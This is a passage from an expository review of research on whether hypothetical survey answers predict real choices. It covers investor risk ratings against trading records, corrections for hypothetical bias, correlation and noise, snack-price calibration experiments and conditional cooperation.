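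Investors seem especially likely to overstate what they would pay for sustainable investments, because a high answer sounds virtuous. *Does the willingness to pay for sustainable investments differ…?* (2025) tested this with 2,153 investors in Germany and France. Each investor chose six times which of four real bond funds to put €500 in, seeing only the funds' sustainability, past returns, fees and share of European issuers. About half were told that ten randomly selected participants would have one of their choices carried out and receive the proceeds a year later. Some of the German investors could also leave the money in a bank account. The table shows the average extra annual fee, in percentage points, that investors would accept for a more sustainable fund.

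| Group | Hypothetical | With real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.06 | 5.83 |
| Germany, with bank account option | 3.97 | 5.51 |
| France | 3.90 | 4.68 |

The hypothetical figures are lower in all three rows. In Germany, the difference was statistically significant with the bank account option but not without it. Participants with a stronger wish for social approval did not prefer sustainable funds more strongly in the hypothetical version either.

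The real stakes were small, however. The ten winners came from 3,545 people, including participants in related experiments, so each had about a 1 in 350 chance of winning. A fee 5 percentage points higher costs €25 on a €500 investment, but at those odds it cost a participant only about 7 cents on average. Investors could therefore have enjoyed a good self-image almost for free in both versions. The study cites reviews which found that paying a few randomly chosen participants changes choices little, if at all. But in Nigeria, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment were slightly more willing to wait through the longer delays than those certain to be paid. The result is good evidence that adding a small chance of payment does not lower the answers, but weaker evidence about what investors would do with their own savings.

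Transport studies find bias in the opposite direction. In one laboratory experiment that Haghani and colleagues review, people who imagined an unexpected wait valued avoiding it only 70% as much as people did in an otherwise identical version with real waiting and real money. Several studies of road tolls also found that drivers pay more to save time than they say they would. The reviewers connect this with the finding that people bid too little to avoid imaginary disgusting food. Like disgusting food, a traffic jam is unpleasant in a way that is hard to feel in advance.

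### Correcting for overstatement

One kind of correction changes how the question is asked. Some researchers use a *cheap talk* script, which tells respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the money were real. Others remind respondents of their budget or have them swear an oath to answer honestly.

A second approach is to give the answers consequences, for example by telling respondents that their answers will help decide whether a policy goes ahead. Field experiments by Vossler and colleagues, described by Haghani and colleagues, suggest that people can then answer truthfully about public goods if they believe they have more than a weak chance of influencing the decision. For consumer goods, the researcher can pick one of the choices at random and carry it out, but only if there is something to deliver. In a study of a new music streaming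 service, answers given this way predicted the same people's behaviour five months after the launch better than purely hypothetical answers did.

*Certainty follow-ups* correct the answers afterwards. People who say yes also rate how sure they are, and the researcher counts only the confident ones as buyers. Suppose 60 out of 100 people say they would buy a product, 40 of them rate their certainty at 8 or more out of 10, and 40 people buy it. A cut-off of 8 gives a forecast that matches sales exactly, but a cut-off of 7 or 9 would have given a different forecast, and a researcher who picks the cut-off after seeing the sales can nearly always get close to them. The cut-off has to work on a new product or a new group of people before anyone relies on it.

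The second part of the review by Haghani and colleagues covers 56 articles that tested corrections in choice experiments. It concludes that the corrections generally reduce hypothetical bias, with some variation, and recommends that every choice experiment use at least one. One study of how motorists respond to driving charges compared their answers with GPS records of their own trips. Both cheap talk and certainty ratings brought the answers and the records closer together.

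The evidence is weaker than the recommendation suggests. The reviewers accepted each article's conclusion about whether its correction had worked. Some articles had no data on real choices and tested only whether the correction changed the hypothetical answers. If a cheap talk script lowers the average answer from $10 to $7, it has had an effect, but the average is more accurate only if people really pay less than $8.50 on average.

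Lowering hypothetical answers that are already too low makes them less accurate. In laboratory experiments on travel time, Hultkrantz and Savsin tied the hypothetical question to an experience people had really had, a method others had proposed for reducing bias. This lowered the stated value of time, which was already below the real value, and so risked widening the gap. Researchers therefore need some evidence about the direction of the bias before choosing a correction.

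One such correction, a script that made all six investors halve their answers, would bring the average answer in case B exactly into line with the average investment. In case A it would create a gap of 17.5 points where there was none. It wouldn't change the order of the answers in either case, so the investor who said 60% would still come first, even though that investor put in less than two of the others did in case A.

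## Testing whether people who say more also do more

To find out whether answers put people in the right order, researchers need a measure that ignores the level, and the usual one is the *Pearson correlation*, written r. For each person, they work out how far the answer (x) lies from the average answer and how far the act (y) lies from the average act, and multiply the two. The product is positive if the person is above both averages or below both, and negative otherwise. The researchers add up the products and divide by the largest total that the spread of the answers and acts would allow:

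r = Σ(x − mean x)(y − mean y) / √[Σ(x − mean x)² × Σ(y − mean y)²]

For the six investors in case A, this gives −150 / 1,750, or about −0.09. In case B it gives 775 / 875, or about 0.89. R², the square of r, is the share of the variation in acts that a straight line through the points accounts for. It is less than 1% in case A and 78% in case B.

With so few people, both figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for case B runs from about 0.26 to 0.99. For case A it runs from about −0.84 to 0.78, so those data don't rule out a strong relation in either direction.

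A correlation also depends on how varied the sample is. In case B, r is only 0.50 among the three investors who gave the lowest answers and 0.50 among the other three. Brokerage clients have all chosen to invest, so their appetite for risk probably varies less than the general public's, and that alone may weaken the correlation in a study of them.

### How noise hides a relation

Someone who rates their appetite for risk at 6 out of 10 on Monday may say 5 on Thursday, and an investor may sell shares one month only because the roof needs repairing. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variation that is not noise of this kind. Noise pulls a correlation towards zero, which statisticians call *attenuation*:

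observed r = true r × √(reliability of answers × reliability of acts)

If the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the square root is about 0.55. Even if people's underlying tendencies matched their answers perfectly, the observed correlation would be only about 0.55. An observed correlation of 0.33 would imply a true one of about 0.60. (The same ceiling applies when a language model predicts its own noisy behaviour.)

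Researchers can estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice. If the noise in the two measurements is unrelated and equally large, the correlation between them equals the reliability. In *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation*, Chapman, Ortoleva and colleagues (2025) asked 1,950 Americans how willing they generally were to take risks, then asked them again about 20 minutes later. The two answers correlated at 0.82. Two versions of a task in which people put a price on a lottery, with real money at stake, correlated at 0.75.

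With those reliabilities, the correlation between answers and choices could have reached 0.78. It was 0.12, or 0.13 after correcting for noise, so noise doesn't explain why it was so weak. The correction may be slightly too small, because people can remember an answer for 20 minutes and repeat it, which makes the question look more reliable than it is.

Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, corrected for noise by using repeated measures as *instruments*. An ordinary regression estimates how steeply acts rise with answers by dividing the covariance of the two (the average product of their deviations from their means) by the variance of the answers. Noise in the answers increases that variance, which makes the estimated slope too shallow.

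Suppose the answers have a variance of 10, half of it noise, and a covariance with the acts of 3. The ordinary estimate of the slope is 3/10, or 0.3. If people answer twice, the researcher can instead divide the 3 by the covariance between the first and second answers. That covariance includes only the variation the two answers share, here 5, so the estimate becomes 3/5, or 0.6. Bokern and colleagues also swapped the roles of the two answers and combined the results to use all the data.

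The method assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated. If someone misreads the question in the same way both times, the method counts the misreading as part of the person's character. Corrected correlations can also be too high. When Chapman and colleagues corrected the correlation between a paid test of altruism and a paid test of trust, they got 1.02, but a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

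Bokern and colleagues studied 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. In surveys in May and June 2020, participants rated from 0 to 10 their willingness to take risks in general, with money, at work and with their health. They also chose between lotteries and between payments on different dates, and one in five participants received the outcome of one of their choices. Official registers showed each household's savings, investments and debts, and whether the participant was self-employed. Participants reported how closely they had followed pandemic advice on keeping their distance and washing their hands.

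The correlations between self-ratings and paid choices ranged from 0.07 to 0.26, or from 0.11 to 0.39 after correcting for noise. But the self-ratings were much better than the paid choices at predicting behaviour outside the survey. People who rated their willingness to take financial risks one standard deviation higher were 11 percentage points more likely to own stocks or bonds, which 30% of the households owned. People who rated their willingness to take career risks one standard deviation higher were 12 percentage points more likely to be self-employed.

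Each of the four self-ratings had a statistically significant relation with at least six of the seven behaviours, while each paid measure had one with at most three. Correcting for noise mostly made existing relations larger and rarely revealed new ones. Limiting the analysis to the 1,114 people who best understood the paid tasks changed the results little.

The correction slightly favoured the self-ratings. Participants repeated them in a different wave but repeated the paid tasks within the same wave, so the correction removed day-to-day fluctuation only from the self-ratings. But the self-ratings also did better than the paid tasks without any correction. A more serious problem is that the registers described 1 January 2020, months before the survey. Being self-employed in January may have led someone to say in May that they were willing to take career risks. Their answer would then match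 their behaviour without showing that such answers can predict it.

### Investors' answers and their trades

In the 1970s, Lewellen, Lease and Schlarbaum combined several years of trading records from an American broker with questionnaire replies from nearly 1,000 of its clients. The questionnaire asked about attitudes to risk, but the researchers left those answers out of their analysis of risk-taking. Merkle (2011), in *Investor Beliefs and Actions*, suspects that they did not trust the answers enough to use them.

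In *Talk and Action*, Dorn and Huberman (2005) compared what clients of a German online broker said about their willingness to take risks with records of their trades going back as far as January 1995. The broker invited about 21,500 current and former clients to complete a questionnaire, and 1,345 did. Those who replied had traded about as heavily as those who didn't. They rated on a four-point scale how willing they were to bear high risk in exchange for high expected returns.

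Clients who said they were most willing to take risks had an average annual portfolio volatility (how widely returns swing) of 45%, compared with 28% for the least willing. The most willing also replaced more than 30% of their portfolio in an average month, compared with less than 10% for the least willing. Self-rated risk aversion alone explained just over 9% of the variation in volatility, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3.

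Dorn and Huberman first tried to explain clients' behaviour from facts such as age, sex, income and wealth. Adding clients' answers about their attitudes, experience and knowledge raised the share of variation explained (R²) from 11% to 21% for portfolio volatility and from 7% to 17% for turnover, the rate at which clients replaced their holdings. But about four-fifths of the variation in each measure remained unexplained, and some of that may be noise in the answers. Clients rated their risk aversion only once, so the reliability of that rating is unknown.

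The records ended in May 2000 and the questionnaire went out in July, so people may have been describing what they had already done, as in the Dutch study. Someone who had spent two years trading technology shares would find it easy to tick the box for high risk.

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Taming the Bias Zoo*, avoided this problem by looking at trades made after the survey. In September 2018, they asked Chinese investors about a long list of possible reasons for trading. They then matched 4,671 of them to their accounts at the Shenzhen Stock Exchange and measured turnover over the next nine months. Two motives stood out:

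- Investors who strongly agreed that they aimed to get rich quickly from a few blockbuster stocks had a monthly turnover 21 percentage points higher than those who strongly disagreed.
- Those who always believed that they knew stocks better than other investors had a turnover 24 points higher than those who never believed it.

Both gaps are less than a fifth of a standard deviation, because turnover varied enormously between investors.

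Only 37% of the investors endorsed the first motive and 18% the second. Almost 70% underestimated the cost of trading, but they traded no more than the others. Ranking motives by popularity would therefore have picked out the wrong ones. Popularity also depends on how a question is worded, but wording that raises everyone's answer by the same amount doesn't change the correlation between answers and trading. Liu and colleagues supported the result on costs with an experiment. They added a page on how much frequent trading costs to the survey at 250 randomly chosen brokerage branches out of 500, and it did not reduce trading.

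The answers about blockbusters also predicted which stocks people bought. Investors who agreed with the statement tended to buy stocks that had more often hit the daily limit on price rises, a sign of the spectacular gains they said they wanted. The relation was highly significant, but R² was below 2.5%, equivalent to a correlation of less than 0.16. With a sample of several thousand, researchers can be almost certain that a relation exists even when it barely helps predict what any one person will do.

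Past trades predicted later turnover much better than survey answers did. When Liu and colleagues sorted investors by how much they had bought such stocks before the survey, the top group's later turnover was 97 points higher than the bottom group's. But these purchases also reflected other motives, including investors' belief that they knew more than others, so they were less useful for explaining why people traded.

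An answer can also predict behaviour without being true. Investors who claimed to know more than others earned no better returns before fees. They were wrong about their knowledge, but their claim still helped to predict how much they would trade.

### When age drives both the answer and the act

A correlation can also arise because something else affects both what people say and what they do. Suppose four younger investors say they would put 60, 60, 80 and 80% of a windfall into shares, and later invest 50, 70, 50 and 70%. Four older investors say 20, 20, 40 and 40%, and later invest 10, 30, 10 and 30%. The correlation (r) is 0.80 across all eight investors but zero within each age group.

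The younger investors might have given high answers because they had read that young people should own shares, and later bought shares because an adviser told them to. If so, they needed no insight into their own behaviour, and an adviser who already knew a client's age would learn nothing more from the answer.

A *partial correlation* measures what is left after allowing for a third variable, here age group (z):

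partial r = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

In this example, the answers and the acts each correlate at about 0.894 with being young. Since 0.894 × 0.894 is 0.80, the top line of the formula is zero, and no correlation between answers and acts remains after adjusting for age. Wealth could have the same effect if rich people both claimed to be relaxed about losses and held more shares because they could afford to.

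In Dorn and Huberman's data, the clients most willing to take risks were 37 years old on average, and the least willing were 45. Younger clients also traded more. But after allowing for age, sex, income, wealth, experience and the other survey answers, predicted monthly turnover still rose from 6% in the least willing group to 15% in the most willing, and volatility from 26% to 39%. The relation between age and turnover disappeared once the analysis included the survey answers. The answers therefore contained information about trading that age did not. Bokern and colleagues also allowed for age, sex, income and wealth in their results on self-ratings.

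Researchers can control only for what they have measured. The friends who persuade someone to trade may also persuade them that they like risk, and brokerage records don't list a client's friends. Controls can also remove too much. If people become more cautious as they age and know it, that is real self-knowledge, but controlling for age discards it.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern among the motives. Testing each motive separately, they found that investors who enjoyed novelty or risk for its own sake traded more. Most of that relation disappeared when they tested all the motives together. Testing thrill-seeking alone would therefore have overstated its link to trading, because other motives accounted for most of it.

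Another way to deal with stable differences between people is to compare each person with themselves over time. Merkle used a survey that repeatedly asked the same online clients of Barclays, a British bank, about their expectations and preferences between September 2008 and September 2010. Merkle also had data on their trades and holdings. A researcher with such data can test whether an investor who becomes more optimistic then takes more risk. The investor's sex and upbringing stay the same, so they can't explain the change. But a market crash may lower an investor's optimism and force a sale in the same month.

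### What a question about attitudes cannot test

Most of the questions in these studies are about attitudes, beliefs or motives. For example, "How willing are you to take risks?" does not describe a situation, and the answer does not name an act. No particular level of volatility corresponds to a rating of 7 out of 10, so researchers can check only whether people with higher ratings take more risk, not whether one person's rating was wrong. The correlations therefore don't show how often investors are wrong when they predict a specific act, such as keeping all their shares through a 30% fall.

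A few of Liu and colleagues' questions did describe a situation. One asked whether the investor would leave a stable job for one with a higher but less certain expected income. People who said they would refuse such offers tended to hold less volatile stocks, so hypothetical choices about work had some relation to real choices about money. Another question asked whether selling or keeping a stock that had gained value would make the investor happier, and those who answered "selling" traded more. Answers to a matching question, about whether selling or keeping a stock that had lost value would hurt more, did not predict turnover.

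A simple rating can predict behaviour better than answers about a hypothetical situation. Dorn and Huberman cite Kapteyn and Teppa, who compared simple ratings of risk attitude with choices between imaginary gambles over lifetime income. The ratings better explained how much of their wealth people held in risky assets. One possible reason is that people can draw on years of experience when they give a rating, while few have ever faced such a gamble.

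### Asking households what a payment made them do

Parker and Souleles tested questions that were closer to a specific act. In 2008, the US government sent payments to about 130 million taxpayers to stimulate the economy. Most single people received $600 and most couples $1,200, with more for children. Parker and Souleles asked households whether the payment had led them mostly to spend more, save more or pay off debt. To answer, people had to recall what they did and compare it with what they would have done without the money.

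Nobody can observe what a particular household would have done without the payment, so researchers can't correlate each household's answer with its actual response. Parker and Souleles instead estimated the effect for groups of households. The government staggered the payments according to the last two digits of people's Social Security numbers, which are effectively random. Parker and Souleles could therefore measure the effect of the payment by comparing the spending of households that had already been paid with that of similar households still waiting.

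The researchers tested this in two datasets, a government survey of household expenditure and a panel of 19,149 households that scanned their shopping. In both, households that said they had mostly spent the money increased their spending much more than those that said they had mostly saved it or paid off debt, so the answers correctly indicated which groups had the larger increase. Households that reported mostly saving or paying off debt also spent some of the money, as the word "mostly" allows.

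Households in the shopping panel also reported dollar amounts. On average, they said they spent $452 because of a payment of about $910, or 50%. Across the two datasets, the average reported effects were similar to those estimated from people's spending. But the question didn't specify a period, so one household might have counted a week's extra spending and another three months'. People may also have left out purchases made on credit. For example, a household that puts $500 down on a car may report only that $500, although the expenditure data would show far more.

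The reported amounts were less good at showing which households spent most. Economists generally expect people with little cash in reserve to spend more of a windfall, and the scanned purchases showed this pattern. But the reported shares hardly differed between households with and without enough savings, or between income groups. A government using those shares to decide who should receive the next payment might conclude that the choice made no difference.

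That conclusion could still be right. In the expenditure survey, total spending did not differ by savings either, and the scanners covered mainly groceries and household goods. Parker and Souleles therefore leave open whether people misreported their spending, the estimates from behaviour were too imprecise, or households with little cash really did not spend more.

### The dispute over self-assessment questions

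Asking people to rate their own patience or generosity takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so researchers can do it in very large surveys. Falk and colleagues tested many such questions against paid choices and kept those that predicted the choices best, a method economists call *experimental validation*. Other researchers have used the resulting questions to compare preferences around the world and to study subjects from trade to education.

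Chapman, Camerer and colleagues challenge the method. They combined eight datasets with about 13,000 observations, including representative samples of Americans. The table compares the correlations they found between self-ratings and paid choices with those Falk and colleagues found among students. The middle column comes from 480 Americans who took two surveys within about a month, the closest match to the original design. The last column comes from a single survey of 1,950 Americans, with a correction for noise.

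| Trait | Falk and colleagues | Chapman and colleagues, two surveys | Chapman and colleagues, one survey, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Impatience | 0.08 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Altruism | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Reciprocity | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Punishing unfairness | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.19 |

After correction, the figures for altruism, reciprocity and punishment are close to the original ones, but those would also rise if someone could correct them. Chapman and colleagues think the difference arose because Falk and colleagues chose the questions that did best in their own sample. Some of those questions will have done well partly by luck that wouldn't carry over to a new sample.

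They also found that four of the six self-ratings correlated more strongly with a paid measure of some other trait than with the paid measure of their own trait. Self-rated risk tolerance, for example, correlated 0.19 with giving money away and 0.13 with taking risks. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way, so the difference could be due to chance. A risk question still has a problem if it predicts generosity about as well as it predicts risk-taking.

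Their main argument is that a correlation between two measures does not make them interchangeable. If self-ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with paid choices, and paid choices have a correlation of 0.22 with income, the correlation between self-ratings and income could still be −0.22. A researcher using self-ratings would then reach the opposite conclusion about who takes risks. If the first correlation is only 0.3, as it was for risk among Falk and colleagues' students, the correlation between self-ratings and income could be anywhere from −0.86 to nearly 1.

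The American data suggest that this matters in practice. Men rated themselves about a third of a standard deviation more willing to take risks than women did. If that difference came from the trait that the paid tasks measure, controlling for people's choices in those tasks should have reduced it, but it stayed almost the same. The pattern was similar for other traits and for other characteristics such as age.

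Chapman and colleagues suggest one source of such differences. People who scored low on a test of reasoning were more likely to choose 0, 5 or 10 on the 11-point scale. This habit has nothing to do with their preferences, but reasoning ability is related to income and education, so the habit could produce misleading correlations with both. Asking the question twice would not remove the error, because the same people would probably round their answers both times.

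These tests use paid choices as the standard for self-ratings. Chapman and colleagues defend that standard because economic theory defines preferences in terms of choices, and because Falk and colleagues used it too. But a choice over a few dollars is only a stand-in for decisions about a career or a lifetime's savings. In Bokern and colleagues' study, the paid tasks predicted those decisions poorly, and the self-ratings predicted them fairly well. If men take more risks in life than their choices in small lotteries suggest, their higher self-ratings may be accurate.

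The two studies' results also differ. After correction, the general question about risk correlated with the paid tasks at 0.30 to 0.39 in the Dutch sample, against 0.13 in the American sample. The studies used different tasks and populations, and neither can show which difference mattered.

Researchers have good reason to avoid self-ratings when estimating how a person values gambles in economic theory. But the Dutch results favour self-ratings for identifying people who are likely to own shares or run a business. Those results can't show whether people's answers predicted their behaviour or reflected what they had already done. To find out, a researcher would have to ask people before they first bought shares or started a business, and then see who did.

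## Forecasting real choices from hypothetical answers

A correlation describes cases in which the researcher has already seen both the answers and the acts. A shop deciding whether to cut a price has only the answers. The predictive check puts the researcher in the shop's position, in four steps:

1. Fit a rule that turns answers into acts, using one set of cases.
2. Freeze the rule.
3. Use it to forecast the acts in new cases from the answers alone.
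4. Compare the errors with those of a baseline forecast that ignores the answers.

In case B, where the six investors put in about half of what they said, the best-fitting straight line is

investment = 2.0 + 0.443 × answer

For a new investor who says 45%, the line gives a forecast of about 22%. Economists call this kind of adjustment *calibration*.

With only six people, the researcher can test the line by *cross-validation*, which means fitting it to five investors, forecasting the sixth, and repeating this until each investor has been left out once. In case B, these forecasts miss by 5.2 percentage points on average. The line fitted to all six investors misses them by only 3.4 points, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Guessing that each investor will match the average of the other five misses by 9.0 points, so using the hypothetical answers improves the forecasts. In case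 A, using the answers makes the forecasts worse, because they miss by 22 points, compared with 18 for guessing the average.

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, analysed predictions by 640 professional behavioural scientists about the results of experiments. The scientists did no better, and often did worse, than simple rules such as assuming that the intervention would have no effect. These were experts' forecasts of other people's behaviour, but forecasts from hypothetical answers need to beat simple rules too.

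### Sales of 189 snacks at a new price

In *Non-Choice Evaluations Predict Behavioral Responses to Changes in Economic Conditions* (2013), Bernheim, Bjorkegren and colleagues tried to forecast how a price change would affect sales without using sales data from the new price. They ran sessions at Stanford in the mid-afternoon, when people tend to be hungry. Each session ended with a 30-minute wait, during which subjects could eat only a snack bought in the experiment.

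Thirty people made real choices about whether to buy each of 189 snacks at 25 cents and at 75 cents, knowing that the experimenters would carry out one of these 378 decisions. Other groups answered hypothetical versions of the same questions, or rated the snacks on things like how tempting or healthy they were and what other people would think of the purchase. Because the hypothetical answers and the real choices came from different people, the researchers compared the share of people who said they would buy each snack with the share who chose to buy it when the choice was real. The method therefore forecasts total sales, not any one person's purchases.

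On average, people actually bought 20.3% of the snacks at 75 cents and 27.8% at 25 cents, a rise of 7.5 percentage points. The hypothetical answers implied a rise of 14.9 points. Forecasting the change for each snack directly from these answers was less accurate than assuming that the price cut would have no effect.

The researchers then pretended that they had seen real purchases only at 75 cents, and fitted a line across the 189 snacks at that price. Its slope was about 0.47. If 10 percentage points more people said they would buy one snack than another, about 4.7 points more really bought it. Multiplying the hypothetical rise by this slope gives a forecast for the price cut:

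0.47 × 14.9 = 7.0 percentage points

This is close to the real 7.5. The rule worked because the answers exaggerated the effect of price about as much as they exaggerated the differences between popular and unpopular snacks. Separate lines fitted at the two prices were almost identical.

The table compares several forecasts of how the price cut changes sales. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error across the snacks. The rules add the forecast change to each snack's real sales at 75 cents.

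| Forecast | Average rise in purchases (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 9.7 |
| Hypothetical answers taken directly | 14.9 | 11.7 |
| Line fitted to one hypothetical question | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Rule using two hypothetical questions | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Rule using all answers and ratings | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Average rise seen in other snacks | 7.5 | 6.1 |

Only the last forecast had the advantage of using real purchases at both prices for 80% of the snacks. The fitted rules did about as well without data on real purchases at 25 cents. Some of the remaining error is chance that no rule could remove, because one person's decision in a group of 30 changes a snack's sales by 3.3 percentage points.

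The simple line was less good at predicting which snacks would respond most to the price. When it forecast a response 10 points larger for one snack than for another, the real difference averaged only about 5 points. When the forecast used all the answers and ratings, the real difference averaged about 9 points. But extra questions did not always help. A selection procedure that could choose among every version of the hypothetical question, but not the ratings, forecast the average effect less accurately than the simple line, which was one of its options. It overstated the effect by 28% when forecasting from the high price and by 55% when forecasting from the low one.

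Choices with a 1 in 378 chance of taking effect may not have seemed real to the people making them. Bernheim and colleagues checked this with another group, who knew that the experimenters would carry out one of five marked choices. For the 15 snacks concerned, this group bought 1.6 percentage points more often, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, which is too imprecise to settle the question. Stronger evidence that the choices seemed real comes from the main groups, who behaved quite differently when the choices were purely hypothetical.

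The test was also easy in some respects. The new cases involved the same snacks in the same laboratory, and the same 30 people made the real choices at both prices. A shop using the rule would be forecasting the choices of different customers in different surroundings.

### Prices and policies that nobody assigned at random

Outside a laboratory, sellers choose their prices. If they charge more for popular snacks, comparing sales of expensive and cheap snacks understates the effect of price. Bernheim, Björkegren and colleagues (2021) developed the method for such situations in *Causal Inference from Hypothetical Evaluations*. They reused the snack data, but kept each snack's real sales at only one price and made the high price more likely for snacks that people valued more. Comparing expensive with cheap snacks then suggested that the higher price cut purchases by 2.5 percentage points instead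 of 7.5.

The new method needs hypothetical answers about every snack at both prices. It first fits the relation between answers and acts, using each snack at the price it really had. It then uses that relation to predict sales at both prices, and takes the average difference. With one question and a straight line of slope b, the calculation is

estimated effect = b × (average answer at the high price − average answer at the low price)

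The researchers tried this with several versions of the question. The table shows the estimated fall in purchases at the higher price, in percentage points. The true fall is 7.5 points. For the two questions about likelihood, only "very likely" counted as a yes.

| Question | Answers taken directly | Answers used in a fitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Would you buy it? | 15.9 | 7.9 |
| The same, with a cheap talk script | 18.8 | 8.3 |
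| How likely are you to buy it? | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| How likely is a peer to buy it? | 9.1 | 4.7 |

The cheap talk script made the direct estimate worse. The question about peers gave the best direct estimate but the worst one after fitting. Its answers had a correlation of 0.64 with real purchases, compared with 0.75 for the standard question. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that people may have answered it more randomly, which would shrink the difference between the two prices. If so, the direct estimate was nearly right because two errors partly cancelled.

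The method depends on several assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness*. Among cases with the same answers, whether a case had the high or the low price must be unrelated to how well it would have sold. If sellers know something about demand that the answers don't reflect, the estimate will be wrong.
- *Invariant mapping*. The same answers must correspond to the same expected behaviour with and without the change. If 40% of people say they would buy one snack at 25 cents and another at 75 cents, real sales of the two should be equal on average.
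- *Overlap or linearity*. Answers about the unseen situation must fall within the range that the researcher has already matched to acts. Otherwise, the shape of the relation must stay the same outside that range.

If every case had the same price, as in the original snack exercise, the first assumption holds automatically, but the other two matter more. Bernheim and colleagues showed this with a question about the most people would pay. The rule predicted a fall of 7.8 points when fitted at 75 cents, but 14.7 points, about twice the true figure, when fitted at 25 cents. At least half of respondents would pay 25 cents for nearly every snack, so the low-price data included almost no unpopular cases. The relation looked straight over the range those data covered but curved below it. A researcher can spot poor overlap from the answers alone, before anyone has acted.

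If the assumptions hold, hypothetical answers can replace a lot of real data. The fitted rule was more than twice as precise as a simple difference in average sales, even with half the snacks randomly assigned to each price. The simple difference would have needed more than 800 snacks to match the precision the rule achieved with 189. The rule had a small bias, but its total error was still lower.

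The researchers also tested the method on a website where people lend to small borrowers. Sponsors offer to match other people's contributions to some loans, but they tend to pick appealing borrowers who would attract money anyway. To measure the true effect of matching, the researchers paid for it on about one in ten new loans, chosen by the last digit of the loan number. Matching raised the speed of fundraising by 1.24 on a roughly logarithmic scale, while a simple comparison of matched and unmatched loans gave an increase of 2.55.

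In the hypothetical survey, 833 online workers looked at loan profiles after the researchers had added or removed a matching label. Estimates based on their answers came close to the experimental figure of 1.24, but the experiment's 95% interval runs from about 0.6 to 1.9, so estimates much further from 1.24 could also have been consistent with it. Because the workers also predicted how quickly each loan would raise money and what a typical user would do, the result supports using surveys to forecast behaviour but doesn't show that people know what they themselves would do.

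### Who cooperates when the money is real

In *Validating a survey measure of conditional cooperation*, Fallucchi, Marietta Leina and Quercia (2026) tested forecasts of which individuals would be *conditional cooperators*, people who cooperate if the other person does and refuse if the other person refuses. The final sample was 259 students at the University of Verona, who completed an online survey at least a week before coming to the laboratory.

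The survey described two people with €10 each. Each could keep the money or send it to the other, who would receive two and a half times as much. Students said what they would do if they chose first, and how they would respond if the other person had already sent or kept the money. The survey also asked about social norms, personality, and preferences such as patience, trust and altruism.

In the laboratory, the students played a game with the same structure for real money. If both players cooperated, each received €15. If neither did, each received €6. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got €19. The researchers presented the game as a table of payments instead of a story, and changed the amounts to make students less likely to repeat their earlier answers from memory. They kept the relative gain from mutual cooperation at 0.6, which is (25 − 10)/25 in the story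 and (15 − 6)/15 in the laboratory.

More than 70% of the students stayed in the same category when the money was real, though some who had said they would cooperate conditionally kept everything. Hypothetical play was the strongest predictor of conditional cooperation. Patience was the next most consistent predictor, but patient students were less likely to cooperate conditionally, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The other preferences, personality traits and views on what was socially appropriate predicted conditional cooperation weakly or not at all.

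The 70% should also be compared with a baseline. If 65% of the students had been conditional cooperators in the paid game, predicting that category for everyone would have been right 65% of the time without using the survey. The comparison between predictors is more informative. Students' choices in the hypothetical game predicted their paid choices better than their answers about how trusting or altruistic they were did, probably because only the hypothetical game described the decision they later faced. Their hypothetical choices may not predict whether they do their share of a group project.

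### A level and the effect of a change

As the Swiss and German surveys showed, answers can be right about a level and wrong about effects, or the reverse. Fitzgerald shows why with a simple model of an experiment that varies both the stakes and something else, such as a product label:

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃(D × S)

Y is the outcome, such as what someone will pay. D is 1 if there is a label and 0 if not, and S is 1 if the stakes are hypothetical and 0 if they are real. The label's real effect is β₁ and its hypothetical effect is β₁ + β₃, so the bias in the effect is β₃. In the earlier example of a sustainability label, the real effect was 20 cents and the hypothetical effect was $2, so β₃ is $1.80.

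Comparing the average hypothetical answer with the average real choice gives a different quantity, β₂ + (share of people who see the label) × β₃. Suppose people's answers are $1 too low without the label and $1 too high with it. If half of them see it, the average bias is zero, but the answers overstate the effect of the label by $2. Most studies of hypothetical bias vary only the stakes, so they can't estimate β₃.

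The three experiments that Fitzgerald re-analysed gave mixed results:

- In the first, people divided €5 between themselves and a stranger, and the money started in either their own envelope or the other person's. Hypothetical stakes raised the amount given by more than 9 percentage points. They shifted the effect of starting with the money in one's own envelope in the opposite direction by an even larger amount, but that estimate was very imprecise.
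- The second tested whether a virtual-reality supermarket changed decisions to buy yogurt. Hypothetical stakes raised the chance of buying by 18 points. The bias in the effect of virtual reality was less than a third as large and not statistically significant, but it didn't differ significantly from the bias in the level either.
- In the third, people compared the answer to a question with an arbitrary number before giving their own estimate. Estimates were about six points higher, on a scale of 100, when nothing depended on them. The bias in the effect of the arbitrary number was close to zero.

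Fitzgerald notes that the third comparison partly reflects scale, because the effect is measured per point of the arbitrary number. Everyone also answered the unpaid question first, so the order may explain some of the difference in level. The three experiments don't show that hypothetical answers usually get effects wrong. The main argument against inferring the bias in an effect from the bias in a level is algebraic.

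Calibration can fail when people exaggerate some influences on their choices more than others. A straight-line rule forecasts an effect by multiplying the change in people's answers by the slope, so overstating every answer by the same amount doesn't affect the forecast. This worked for snack prices because people exaggerated different influences to a similar degree. But for the label, which had a hypothetical effect of $2, a rule with a slope of 0.47 would forecast 94 cents, when the real effect was 20 cents. If people exaggerate their concern for sustainability more than their response to price, a rule learned from prices will not correct their answers about the label.

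### Nudges in surveys and in the field

A *nudge* is a small change in how someone presents a choice, meant to influence what people do without removing any options. In *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025), Gandhi, Kiyawat, Camerer and Watts took five recent field studies of nudges and wrote four hypothetical versions of each. The 20 hypothetical experiments had 16,114 participants.

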